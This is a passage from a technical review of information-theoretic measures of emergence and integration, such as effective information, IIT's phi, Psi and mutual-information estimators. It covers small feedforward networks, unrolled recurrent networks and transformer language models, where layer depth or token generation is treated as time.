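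The feedforward agents have no memory, so their activations depend only on the current observation and can affect the next activations only through the action and the environment's response to it. The complete state therefore has to include the environment, and any synergy across time belongs to the loop between agent and environment. A recurrent agent also passes a state directly from one step to the next, yet the alignment scores of the two architectures did not differ significantly.

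## Small feedforward networks, where one layer acts on the next

Each layer's activations in a feedforward network determine those of the next, so the network has a causal order even though it has no time steps of its own. EI, the information that a randomly set state carries about its successor, fits this order more easily than Ψ or ΦID because it can compare states of different sets of variables. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) used EI to track the connections between layers as small networks learned.

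### Random activations in one layer

To measure a layer's EI, Marrow and colleagues set all its units to independent random values, record the next layer's activations, and sort each unit's activations into equal bins. EI is the mutual information between the joint binned states of the two layers.

How much information reaches the next layer depends on the weights. When a single connection has a small weight, the receiving unit hardly responds to its input and EI is close to zero. EI peaks at a moderate weight, about 2.7 for a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1. With a much larger weight, the unit's output is near its maximum for most inputs, so it again carries little information about them. The largest weights in a network therefore need not be the most informative.

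Marrow and colleagues trained two kinds of network. One sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements and has layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other recognises handwritten digits from MNIST and has layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. To keep EI computable, they shrank the digit images from 28×28 pixels to 5×5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4. They trained each network three times from different starting weights and estimated each EI value from 10 million random samples. EI changed most when the loss, the network's training error, fell fastest, and was roughly flat once the networks began to overfit.

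This match is weaker evidence than it seems. In gradient descent with small steps, the weights move at a speed proportional to the length of the gradient, and the loss falls at a rate proportional to the square of that length. The weights therefore move fastest when the loss falls fastest, and almost any smooth function of the weights will tend to change most then. Comparing EI with a simpler function, such as the average size of the weights, would show whether EI adds anything.

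In these experiments, "now" is one layer and "next" is the layer it feeds, so no variable occurs at both moments. Each pair of layers has its own EI, so it doesn't matter that the transition law differs from layer to layer. Each noise sample is an independent trial, and shuffling the trials would leave EI unchanged, although the study's preprint calls the samples a time series. Training epochs only index repeated measurements, as they did for the reservoir.

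Marrow and colleagues compare EI across layers and epochs. They don't compare a coarse description with a fine one, so their results don't concern causal emergence. Hoel's test for emergence would be hard to apply here because it needs the same grouping of states at both moments, and a grouping of the iris network's four input units can't also be a grouping of the five hidden units they feed.

They prefer random activations to real data because a network that generalises must handle inputs it has never seen, and a measure based on one data set gives little information about how it will handle them. This argument works for the input layer but less well for the hidden layers. The iris network has four inputs and five units in its first hidden layer, so the activations that inputs can produce in that layer form a surface of at most four dimensions inside a five-dimensional cube. A random setting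 of the five units almost never falls on that surface. The layer's EI therefore mostly describes responses to states that no input can cause.

Because these networks are deterministic and have continuous activations, the mutual information would grow without bound as the bins became finer. EI therefore depends on the bin width as well as the network, so Marrow and colleagues keep the bins fixed and interpret changes in EI. The preprint shows that, with 8 bins per unit, EI levels off by 10 million samples in layers up to six units wide. The input layer of the digit network, however, has 25 units. Even with two bins per unit it has about 34 million joint states, more than the number of samples, and with eight bins practically every sample is a state seen only once. Each observed input state then appears to determine its successor exactly, so an estimate taken directly from the counts equals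 the entropy of the next layer. That layer has only six units, so its entropy levels off within 10 million samples, and the EI estimate can look converged while being too high.

*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) avoids bins by treating the network's output as the centre of a Gaussian whose spread comes from the network's prediction error on a data set. It divides the resulting EI by the number of input dimensions so that networks of different sizes can be compared. However, a smaller error narrows the Gaussian and so raises EI, even if the function's sensitivity to its inputs doesn't change. EI measured this way would tend to rise during training almost by definition, and it is no longer independent of the data.

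### Integrated information without feedback

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Tononi founded, assigns φ = 0 to every feedforward network. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, explain that the input to such a network comes from outside and its output does not return to any of its elements, so the system has neither causes nor effects within itself. Yet the units of one layer can still act jointly on the next. To measure these joint effects, Marrow and colleagues define feedforward integrated information as

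φ_feedforward = EI − Σ_i,j I(i ; j),

where i runs over the units of the first layer, j runs over those of the second, and all units of the first layer receive noise at once. This formula also avoids two costly calculations, a search through every way of partitioning the layer and a full partial information decomposition.

φ_feedforward resembles Φ_WMS, the whole-minus-sum measure, but Φ_WMS subtracts only the information each unit carries about its own next value. Here no unit has a next value, so the sum has to cover every input-output pair. If one output computes the parity of two binary inputs, the inputs together determine the output and EI is 1 bit. Neither input alone carries any information about the output, so the sum is zero and φ_feedforward is 1 bit. If two outputs both copy one binary input, EI is again 1 bit, since there is only one bit to transmit, but each of the two pairs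 contributes 1 bit to the sum, so φ_feedforward is −1 bit.

The copying example gives a negative value without any noise, although Marrow and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the joint effects are mostly noisy. Injected noise makes the inputs independent, so knowing one input never reduces what another reveals about an output. The inputs together therefore carry at least as much information about a single output as the sum of what each carries alone. With exact values, φ_feedforward can be negative only if several outputs carry the same information, which the formula counts once per output. Marrow and colleagues also remark that EI equals the sum whenever each unit receives a single connection, but the example shows that this holds only if no unit feeds more than one other.

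In Marrow and colleagues' experiments, the digit networks developed more feedforward integrated information than the iris networks. They attribute this to the harder task, which requires more joint effects. The two networks also differ in layer width, and a direct estimate of EI for the 25-unit layer is too high, which raises its φ_feedforward. Training the same architecture on an easy and a hard task would separate these explanations.

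Marrow and colleagues also express EI as sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection would transmit if it were the only one, and degeneracy is the information lost because connections overlap. During training, the layers of the digit networks moved further apart in sensitivity and degeneracy than those of the iris networks. In a digit network with five hidden layers, however, both quantities hardly changed in any of the five. They conclude that the added layers were redundant. But this network became as accurate as the others, so a network can learn the task with little change in either quantity in its hidden layers.

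Later work has followed layers through training without treating one layer as the successor of another. *Shannon observables* (2025) measures how much redundant information the units of a layer carry about the correct label. In three hidden layers of equal size, redundancy rose sharply during the first epoch. It then settled at a lower level in the first layer, but dipped and rose again in the two deeper ones. All the layers share one target, the label, so depth only identifies where each measurement was made, and the analysis needs no time axis.

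### A recurrent network unrolled into layers

Layers can also be made to represent time steps. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes how to unroll a recurrent network that runs for a limited time. Unrolling makes a separate copy of the network's units for each time step and connects each copy to the next with the original weights, which produces a feedforward network that computes the same function. If depth is ever a good substitute for time, it should be in a network built this way.

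He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, use two small systems to show how far sameness of function extends. The first is a recurrent network of four binary units. Each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and the units are correct with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a chain in which the first unit is a fair coin and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. In both systems, the input is the initial state of unit 1. The output is the state, two updates later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

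To see that the outputs agree, write each unit as S = +1 when off and −1 when on, so that a parity becomes a product. In the recurrent network,

S_i(t+1) = Z_i(t+1) × (product of the other three S_j(t)),

where Z_i is +1 if the unit computes correctly and −1 if it errs. After two updates, S₁ contains the starting value of unit 1 three times and that of every other unit twice. Squares of ±1 equal 1, so what remains is the starting value of unit 1 times four independent noise terms. The averages of these terms are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is 0.155. The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2 = 0.578, whatever the other units were doing. In the chain, the signal passes through two copying steps with an average of 0.394 each, and 0.394² is also 0.155.

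No experiment that sets the input and reads the output after two updates can distinguish the systems. Their integrated information nevertheless differs. The current version of IIT considers every way of cutting connections, selects the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, and reports the damage. In the recurrent network, this cut isolates the least reliable unit from its inputs and turns it into a fair coin. All four units compute correctly with probability 0.44, and the cut makes that outcome less likely by a factor of 0.78/0.5, so

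φ = 0.44 × log₂(1.56) = 0.28 bits.

In the chain, the first unit has no inputs. Cutting all connections into it changes nothing, the damage is zero, and so is φ.

The size of φ in the recurrent network is sensitive to small changes in the units' reliability. If all four units had the same reliability of about 0.82, φ would be 1.13 bits. He and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small decrease in one unit's reliability lowers φ to 0.33 bits, because a different cut is then selected. The chain's φ of zero does not depend on such a choice of cut.

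The chain matches the recurrent network only at a delay of two updates, and other recordings distinguish the two quickly. He and colleagues calculate that, with a sensor that errs in 10% of trials, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. The chain is not an unrolled copy of the recurrent network, which would be harder to tell apart from the original. He and colleagues prove that every network whose units update independently, given the previous state, has an unrolled copy, and that the copy's φ is always zero.

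For n units and T updates, the copy has T + 1 layers of n units. The experimenter sets each unit in layer 0 at the start by a fair coin flip. Unit i in each later layer follows the same rule as unit i of the original network, but takes its inputs from the layer below. For every t from 1 to T, layer t at time t then has the same distribution as the original network at time t. But layer 0 has no inputs, so cutting the connections into it changes nothing, and φ is zero in every state. The argument is the same as for the chain and applies at any size.

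What follows for the other measures is easy to derive. Let p_t be the distribution of states at step t, and let K be the transition law. In the recurrent network, the joint distribution of successive states is

P(x_t, x_t+1) = p_t(x_t) K(x_t+1 | x_t).

The same equation holds for the copy at every step if we treat layer t as the copy's state at time t and give layer 0 the recurrent network's initial distribution. Once the analyst has matched unit i in one layer with unit i in the next, the TDMI, Φ_WMS and the ΦID atoms depend only on P. Ψ also depends only on P if V is the same function of each layer. All of these measures must therefore have the same values for both networks.

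In the parity network, for example, all 16 states remain equally likely if they start that way. The four units then transmit 0.24, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.39 bits about the previous state, for a total TDMI of 1.25 bits. No unit's current value predicts its next value, so Φ_WMS is also 1.25 bits.

| Quantity | Recurrent parity network | Copying chain | Unrolled parity network, layer t read at time t |
|---|---|---|---|
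| Probability that output equals input after two updates | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| TDMI over one step (bits) | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| Φ_WMS over one step (bits) | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| φ of the physical units (bits) | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

The unrolled network differs from the original only if one follows the same physical units through time. After one update, unit 1 of the original holds a noisy parity, whereas unit 1 in layer 0 of the copy holds the result of a fresh coin toss. This difference does not appear when one reads layer t at time t, because each step reads new units. EI also depends on which units make up the system. It is 1.25 bits from one layer to the next, as in the original, but 2.5 bits if one randomises all 12 units of the two-step copy and lets them update together, because two pairs of layers transmit at once.

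A recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour. Critics of IIT argue that no behavioural evidence could therefore support a theory that assigns consciousness to the recurrent network and denies it to the feedforward one. One reply is that internal recordings can decide between such implementations, even though behaviour alone cannot. When depth serves as time, measures such as TDMI and Ψ cannot detect whether a system has physical feedback, so a positive value in a stack of layers is not evidence of the kind of integration that φ requires.

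A related construction keeps the number of units the same. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, build pairs of systems whose states follow one another in exactly corresponding order, although Φ (their symbol for integrated information) is positive in one and zero in the other. Only the binary labels of the states differ. A cycle of four states illustrates this. With the labels 00, 01, 11, 10, in order, the first bit always takes the second bit's old value and the second takes the opposite of the first's, so each depends on the other. With the labels 00, 01, 10, 11, the second bit flips at every step regardless of the first, so influence between the bits runs only from the second to the first.

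When all four states are equally likely, the TDMI is 2 bits under both labellings, but Φ_WMS is 2 bits under the first and 1 bit under the second. Relabelling can therefore change a measure that compares a whole with its parts, but not measures of whole states. Unrolling preserves both kinds of measure if the units stay matched. Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness should not depend on such labels. A defender of φ can answer that the labels describe which physical units exist and how they are wired, which is what the theory is about.

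### Shared weights and the fixed transition law

An unrolled network has the same weights between every pair of layers, unlike the iris and digit networks. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, connect recurrent networks to residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running total, as transformers do. A residual network whose layers all share their weights is identical to a recurrent network whose law stays the same over time, while one whose layers each have their own weights corresponds to a system whose law changes at every step. *NAIS-Net* (2018) makes the same distinction, treating the layer index as a time index when the weights are tied and the network as a time-varying system when they are not.

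Shared weights give EI a single value for all steps, such as the 1.25 bits above, whereas Marrow and colleagues need a separate value for each pair of layers. They also determine which units correspond across layers. In an ordinary feedforward network, reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes no output, so the third unit of one layer has no special relation to the third unit of the next. Φ_WMS and ΦID depend on that relation, as the two coins with swapped labels showed. When every layer applies the same weights, the correspondence is no longer arbitrary, because reordering one layer alone would make its weights differ from the others.

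A network without shared weights can also have a fixed law, if the units of all its layers are treated as a single system that updates by the same rule at every tick of a clock. But time is then measured by the clock rather than by depth, and φ is zero under this description.

One might object that this overstates the distinction between layers and time steps, since every recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into a feedforward one. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) hold that the two networks can compute the same things, although their implementations clearly differ. If steps count as time in the recurrent network, it seems inconsistent to deny that layers do in the unrolled one.

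The objection holds for an unrolled network, because the joint distributions are equal, but not for feedforward networks in general. Unrolling always produces layers with matching units and repeated weights. The digit network has a layer of 25 units followed by a layer of 6, so it is not an unrolled version of any six-unit network. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that a deep network can be compressed into a recurrent one only when there is a function that can usefully be applied repeatedly. They also note that an unrolled network may need more units and connections than a brain or a computer can hold, so the two forms are not always interchangeable in practice.

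Similar performance between deep and recurrent networks does not show that the transition law is fixed either. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) reports that image networks follow the same trends whether they gain depth by adding new layers or by repeating a shared one. Liao and Poggio found that a residual network kept most of its accuracy on small colour images when its layers shared weights. Accuracy fell when the layers also shared the statistics used to rescale activations, and Liao and Poggio restored it by computing those statistics separately for each step. The weights then repeat, but the complete transition law still changes slightly from step to step.

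An analyst can also add repetition to a network that has none. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes how to cut off a trained feedforward network at a layer as wide as its input and repeatedly feed that layer's output back in as input. The iterated network may settle to a fixed point, cycle or behave chaotically, and vision models that perform well tend to lie near the edge of chaos. The same law then applies at every step, for as many steps as the analyst wants. However, the iterated system is built from the network, which in normal use runs once and never receives its own output.

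Some recent language models do repeat their layers in normal use. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies four models that pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. The law is the same on every pass but differs between layers within the block, so one step of time has to be a complete pass. Some of the models also have unshared layers before and after the loop, which are not repeated. If the block receives the original input again on every pass, the complete state includes that input.

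Even then, persistence is a problem for the measures. Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 mathematics problems and compared the activations on each pass with those after 128 passes. Three of the four models settled quickly to fixed points, where a further pass changes almost nothing, while the fourth kept drifting. Near a fixed point, each coordinate's present value predicts its next value almost perfectly across different problems. Slowly changing coordinates can give a positive Ψ without interacting, as the two unconnected units did, and this Ψ grows without limit as the autocorrelation approaches 1. Ψ could therefore be highest on the passes that change the activations least.

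## Language models with depth as time

Most language models run each text once through a stack of different layers. In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat the passage through these layers, or transformer blocks, as a Markov process. They define a measure on it, information emergence, that is meant to capture how well a model extracts meaning from a sequence of tokens. They distinguish it from the better-known use of "emergence" for abilities that appear only in larger models.

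### A phrase and its tokens read alone

For block l and a sequence of T tokens, the measure is

E(l) = I(M_l ; M_l+1) − (1/T) Σ_t I(m^t_l ; m^t_l+1).

M_l is the macro-variable as it enters the block, and M_l+1 is the same variable as it leaves. Chen and colleagues use the vector at the last token's position, because in these models only the last position receives information from the whole sequence. Each micro-variable m^t should depend on a single token. Only the first position of a text meets that condition, so they run each token through the model on its own.

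Their example is the phrase "large language model", which has three tokens. They run the model on the whole phrase and record the vector at "model" before and after block l. This pair belongs to the macro-variable. They then run the model on "large", "language" and "model" separately, recording the vector before and after the same block each time. Mutual information needs a distribution, and one phrase gives only one pair of vectors per variable, so they repeat this for many sequences of equal length. E(l) is the mutual information for the whole phrase minus the average for the three single tokens. They interpret a positive value as a sign that the block captures the collective meaning of the tokens.

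Chen and colleagues motivate E(l) with the parity example of Rosas and colleagues, but E(l) differs from Ψ in what it subtracts. Ψ subtracts the sum of the information each part gives about the macro-variable's next value, while E(l) subtracts the average information each token gives about its own next state. For the two fair coins that keep their faces, with the pair as the macro-variable, a measure built like E(l) gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, while Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A positive E(l) therefore doesn't imply synergy, and the proof behind Ψ doesn't apply to E(l).

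The experiments covered GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL, Gemma and OpenLlama, which have between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. Each data set held roughly 300,000 sequences or more. Some data sets contained artificial lists, such as every ordered choice of four out of 25 countries, separated by commas. Others contained the first eight tokens of sentences from two large question-and-answer collections. To estimate mutual information, Chen and colleagues trained a ten-layer neural network for each pair of successive states.

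They report that E rises with every token in natural text and levels off around the sixth. In the lists, it rises only when a new entry appears. E is higher for larger models, and it rises sharply over the same range of model sizes as performance on eight arithmetic tasks. Text written by other language models scores higher than human text. With vectors from GPT-2 XL, the final value is about 19 bits for human answers, 39 for GPT-4's and 45 for Claude 3 Opus's. They also link unstable values of E to a kind of hallucination. When they prompted GPT-2 XL with lists of countries, its accuracy in naming another fell from 88% after four entries to 22% after six, while the standard deviation of E nearly tripled.

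Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the conference version at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, with the same title but a different author order. Its abstract describes the metric, the estimator and the two kinds of text in the same words as before, and omits only the link to the code.

### What a deterministic network does to mutual information

Once the weights are fixed, a forward pass always produces the same vectors from the same text, so the only randomness in E(l) comes from the choice of texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts produce different vectors at the last position, except for a set of weights with probability zero. The result holds at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps, if the network's components are smooth enough. In billions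 of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two texts with the same vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof.

A model cut off after any block is itself a smaller transformer, so the theorem applies at every depth from the first block's output onwards. The vector that enters a later block identifies the text exactly, and so does the vector that leaves it. The mutual information between them is then simply the entropy of the text, and

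E(l) = H(whole sequence) − average of H(single token).

This value is the same at every depth and for every model, including an untrained one. It would be the same even for a block that added nothing to the residual stream. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2018) describes the same problem in ordinary deterministic networks, where the information between input and hidden layer is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. Any change an analyst measures must come from the estimation.

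The lists of countries allow a direct check because their possible beginnings can be counted. There are 25 possible first countries, 25 × 24 = 600 possible first pairs, and so on, and all beginnings of the same length are equally frequent. The exact information between successive states is the logarithm of this count, and the table compares it with the estimates of Chen and colleagues.

| Countries read | Different beginnings | Exact value (bits) | GPT-2 XL | Gemma | OpenLlama |
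|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.23 | 9.46 | 9.44 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.75 | 15.32 | 15.27 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 303,600 | 18.21 | 28.44 | 44.08 | 52.28 |

For up to three countries, the estimates are close to the entropy of the list and hardly differ between models. With four countries, they exceed the largest possible value. OpenLlama's estimate rises to 85.61 bits at the comma after the fourth country, even though that comma carries no information. Estimates can also be wrong at the start of a list, as with the first entry in a list of 16 animals, where the estimate is 2.83 bits instead of 4.

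The overshoot has a plausible cause in the estimator, which adapts a method called MINE. A neural network f gives every pair of vectors a score. Matched pairs come from the same sequence, before and after a block, and mismatched pairs come from two different sequences. The network learns to maximise the right-hand side of

I ≥ (mean of f over matched pairs) − ln(mean of e^f over mismatched pairs).

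After one country, thousands of sequences share the same beginning, so many mismatched pairs are identical to matched ones, which limits how far f can separate the two groups. After four countries, every sequence is unique and no mismatched pair in the data is identical to a matched one. If f learned to score every matched pair 100 and every mismatched pair 0, the estimate would be 100 nats, whatever the true value.

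In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) use this extreme case to explain why the formula is unreliable. They prove that no method can guarantee a lower bound much larger than the logarithm of the sample size unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. For the formula above, the limit with 300,000 samples is about 18.2 bits. They also found an error in the proof that MINE converges with a manageable number of samples. Chen and colleagues keep the highest value that the estimator reaches in 10,000 rounds of training, which adds further upward bias.

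If this explanation is right, E should jump at the entry that makes every sequence unique, which is the fourth for countries and the fifth for animals and colours. In GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL and OpenLlama, E increases most at that entry in all three lists. For OpenLlama, it jumps by 45 bits at the fourth country, 35 at the fifth animal and 28 at the fifth colour. Gemma fits the pattern for countries, but its largest increase comes one entry later for animals and colours.

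Most of the reported findings then have simpler explanations. E rises only with new entries because a comma that always appears in the same place has no entropy. The plateau in natural text is at 17 to 18 bits in GPT-2 XL, close to the 18.2 bits that 300,000 distinct sequences can carry, so a larger sample might move it. In the country lists, the models differ much only where the estimates are impossible. The unstable values during GPT-2 XL's repetitions reach 82 bits after six entries, although even the most varied of the three lists has only 27 bits of entropy by then. GPT-2 XL does become less accurate, but E doesn't explain the drop.

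The comparison of human and machine-written text is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues say machine-written text scores higher because language models choose probable tokens. But predictable text has lower entropy, so it would score lower if the values were exact. The measured difference could come from greater variety in the machine-written sample or from the estimator, and E alone is not enough to tell which.

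### Giving the measure a resolution

Better estimators would not make E(l) more useful, because a perfect one would return the entropy of the text. The analyst has to decide which differences between vectors are large enough to count. Goldfeld and colleagues do this by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which makes mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Mutual information then falls when training moves the representations of similar inputs so close together that the noise makes them hard to distinguish. In an image classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors almost unchanged (51 instead of 50), while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. An analyst can therefore choose a noise level that has little effect on the network's accuracy.

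The estimator's guaranteed accuracy worsens exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For one experiment, the guarantee would have required 4 billion samples, though 4 million gave stable results in practice. The residual stream of a language model has thousands of coordinates. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimators can still work on such large vectors if the dependence between them involves only a few underlying dimensions and the sample is large enough to resolve those dimensions. Its tests reached about 10 bits of mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that the number of samples MINE-type estimators need grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

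*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead sorts the vectors into a limited number of categories and counts how often each combination occurs. The result then describes the relation between categories and depends on how the analyst formed them. Marrow and colleagues' results for small feedforward networks similarly depended on bin width.

### The complete state and the parts

Chen and colleagues make a Markov assumption about the whole sequence, in which the next vector at a position depends on the current vectors at that position and all earlier positions. But their formula tracks only the last position. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, define the state as the vectors of all tokens at a given layer, because attention makes each position's update depend on the others.

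The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues complicates this objection. If the last vector identifies the text, it also determines every other vector, and in that sense it is a complete state by itself. But the information may lie in arbitrarily fine differences between vectors, which later layers may never use. The theorem also applies only to vectors that the network produces from texts. An experimenter who overwrites the vector at "language" during a pass can change the next vector at "model" without changing the current one. For a causal claim, the complete state is therefore the whole sequence of vectors.

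The micro-variables have a different problem, which is that they come from separate passes. Changing the vector for "language" in the pass that reads only "language" does not affect the pass that reads the phrase. E(l) therefore compares one system with three others that are not parts of it. Averages over many texts can still differ between the two kinds of pass, but that difference does not measure how the positions within one pass act together.

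One could apply Ψ in its original form, with the vectors at all positions of a single pass as the parts and any function V of them as the macro-variable. With exact values, Ψ could then never be positive after the first block. The last position's vector identifies the text, so it also determines V at the next layer, and I(last position; V_l+1) = H(V_l+1). Since V cannot predict its next value with more than H(V_l+1),

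Ψ ≤ H(V_l+1) − I(last position; V_l+1) = 0,

even before one subtracts the other positions. A positive Ψ between layers would depend on the noise, the categories or the limits of the estimator, which makes it essential to report them.

The samples also differ from those of a recurrent network. Each text is a separate trial that contributes one pair of vectors per block. This sampling method is sound, like the independent Game of Life runs of Rosas and colleagues, and does not require stationarity across depth. But the spread of states comes from the data set rather than the network.

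### Copying and changing laws

Chen and colleagues omit the copying in the residual stream from their explanatory diagram for simplicity but include it in their calculations. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 text samples to see how much the copying matters. They took two readings per layer, one before attention and one before the block that processes each position separately, which gave 64 successive states of 4,096 coordinates each. For most coordinates, the values in successive states correlated strongly across the samples. The average correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

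Correlations of this size can produce a positive Ψ without any interaction between units. For two unconnected units whose sum is V, Ψ is 0.13 nats at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.56 nats at 0.95. A rise in Ψ towards the later layers could therefore occur simply because each layer changes a smaller share of what it receives.

Fernando and Guitchounts also estimated the mutual information between a coordinate's successive values. The estimate fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They suggest that the network replaces complex nonlinear relationships with simpler linear ones. For jointly Gaussian variables, higher correlation always means more mutual information, so the result requires either strongly nonlinear dependence in the early layers or an estimation error that varies with depth. Repeating the estimate on artificial data with the same correlations would help to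 distinguish these explanations.

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted one linear map to all the layer transitions of Qwen2.5-3B, separately for each of 57 exam subjects. On five of these subjects, they compared the map with a baseline that assumes each layer copies its input. The baseline's average error was 24.5% of the state's size, and the map's was 19.0%. Most of the map's accuracy therefore came from copying, and the map removed about a fifth of the remaining error.

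The same fitted map explained about 99% of the variance through most of the middle layers, 73% in the last step, and none in the step from token embeddings to the first layer's output. A fixed law is thus a reasonable approximation for single steps in the middle of the network, though each prediction started from the true state, so errors could not accumulate.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobian of every layer in three models. This matrix describes how a tiny change in the vector entering a layer alters the vector leaving it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers mostly rotate such changes into new directions, while the late layers tend to stretch or shrink them along the directions they already have. An index of this second behaviour, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, rises from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29.

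The rise comes largely from copying. When the researchers removed the copied part, the index stayed below about 0.2 at every depth. The size of the layer's own contribution, relative to the full Jacobian, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Greater self-prediction in late layers would reflect this change in proportions. However, the Jacobians cover only part of the law, because the researchers passed each vector through its layer without the other tokens.

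They also multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers to see how a small change at the start affects the end. Only the equivalent of about seven of the 4,096 directions had an appreciable effect. This is consistent with the theorem that no information disappears, because two texts can remain distinguishable in principle even when nearly all the differences between them have shrunk to almost nothing. Exact mutual information doesn't distinguish these tiny differences from large ones, which is another reason to give the measure a resolution.

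### Depth as the time of a differential equation

The best argument for treating depth as time comes from the form of the residual update. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation by taking small steps:

x(t + Δ) = x(t) + Δ · F(x(t), t).

With Δ = 1, this is the rule of a residual network. The old vector is x(t), F is what the layer computes, and t is the layer number. F may depend on t, so layers can have different weights. *Transformer Dynamics*, by Fernando and Guitchounts, describes a 2019 proposal by Yiping Lu and colleagues to treat tokens as particles that move through space from layer to layer, driven by an external force and by forces between the particles. Lu and colleagues then replaced Euler's method with a more refined numerical scheme to obtain a different architecture.

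The analogy is most accurate when each step is small. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average step changes the state by about a quarter of its size, and the first and last steps do not continue the pattern of the middle ones in any simple way. Nishikawa and colleagues use the equation's form to organise their analysis but do not assume that the layers approach a continuous flow. They call the system non-autonomous, meaning that its law depends explicitly on time, here the layer number. Even an exact flow would not make E(l) informative, because solutions of a well-behaved differential equation never merge, so the information about the starting point stays constant.

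Treating depth as time can still reveal structure that a measure of total information misses. In their 2025 study, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate against its rate of change and counted the curve's rotations. They found an average of 10.7 rotations over the 64 states, and about zero when they shuffled the layers. The order of the layers evidently matters, but shuffling is a weak control. Any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in one direction on such a plot, because it rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when the rate is negative. A sequence of random updates would be a better comparison.

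They also displaced the vector for one prompt to other points in a two-dimensional summary of the states and let the remaining layers run. The trajectories tended to return towards their normal course after displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after displacements at the first or last layer. Copying alone would preserve the displacement, so the return is evidence that the middle layers correct it, at least for that prompt.

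Nishikawa and colleagues switched off what attention adds to the earlier tokens' vectors in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers, from a chosen layer onwards. They then measured how the model's predictions changed. The changes were generally smaller when they began at a later layer, although the layer at which a prediction settled varied between tokens. They conclude that attention first reorganises the sequence and that the later layers mainly refine each token's vector separately. They show detailed results for two prompts, so this difference between earlier and later layers may not be general.

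Depth is a suitable time axis for studying how a network turns a given text into a prediction, which is the aim of these experiments. It is less suitable for studying whether a pattern sustains itself. A flock can keep its shape for as long as the birds keep updating their positions, whereas a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, and its final vector is not fed back into the first layer. If a macro-variable's value at one layer predicts its value at the next, this may only reflect content that the residual stream has carried forward. The model's output influences its later activity only when the software appends a new token to the text and runs the model again.

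## Attention heads followed from one generated token to the next

An analyst who treats each generation step as a time step can follow the same attention heads for as long as the text continues. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used this time axis to look for synergy and redundancy between heads.

### From responses to a ranking of heads

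Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and emotional understanding. For each prompt, the model generated 100 tokens. At every token they recorded the size of each head's output,

a(h,t) = ‖ softmax( q_t K_tᵀ / √d ) V_t ‖,

where q_t is the head's query for the current token, K_t and V_t hold its keys and values for all tokens so far, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the matches between query and keys into weights that add up to 1, and the double bars denote the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Each response thus reduces a head to a series of 100 numbers.

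They applied ΦID to every pair of heads, comparing each token with the next, and used Syn→Syn to measure synergy and Red→Red to measure redundancy. They averaged these values over time and prompts, then averaged each head's values over all the pairs that include it. Finally, they ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

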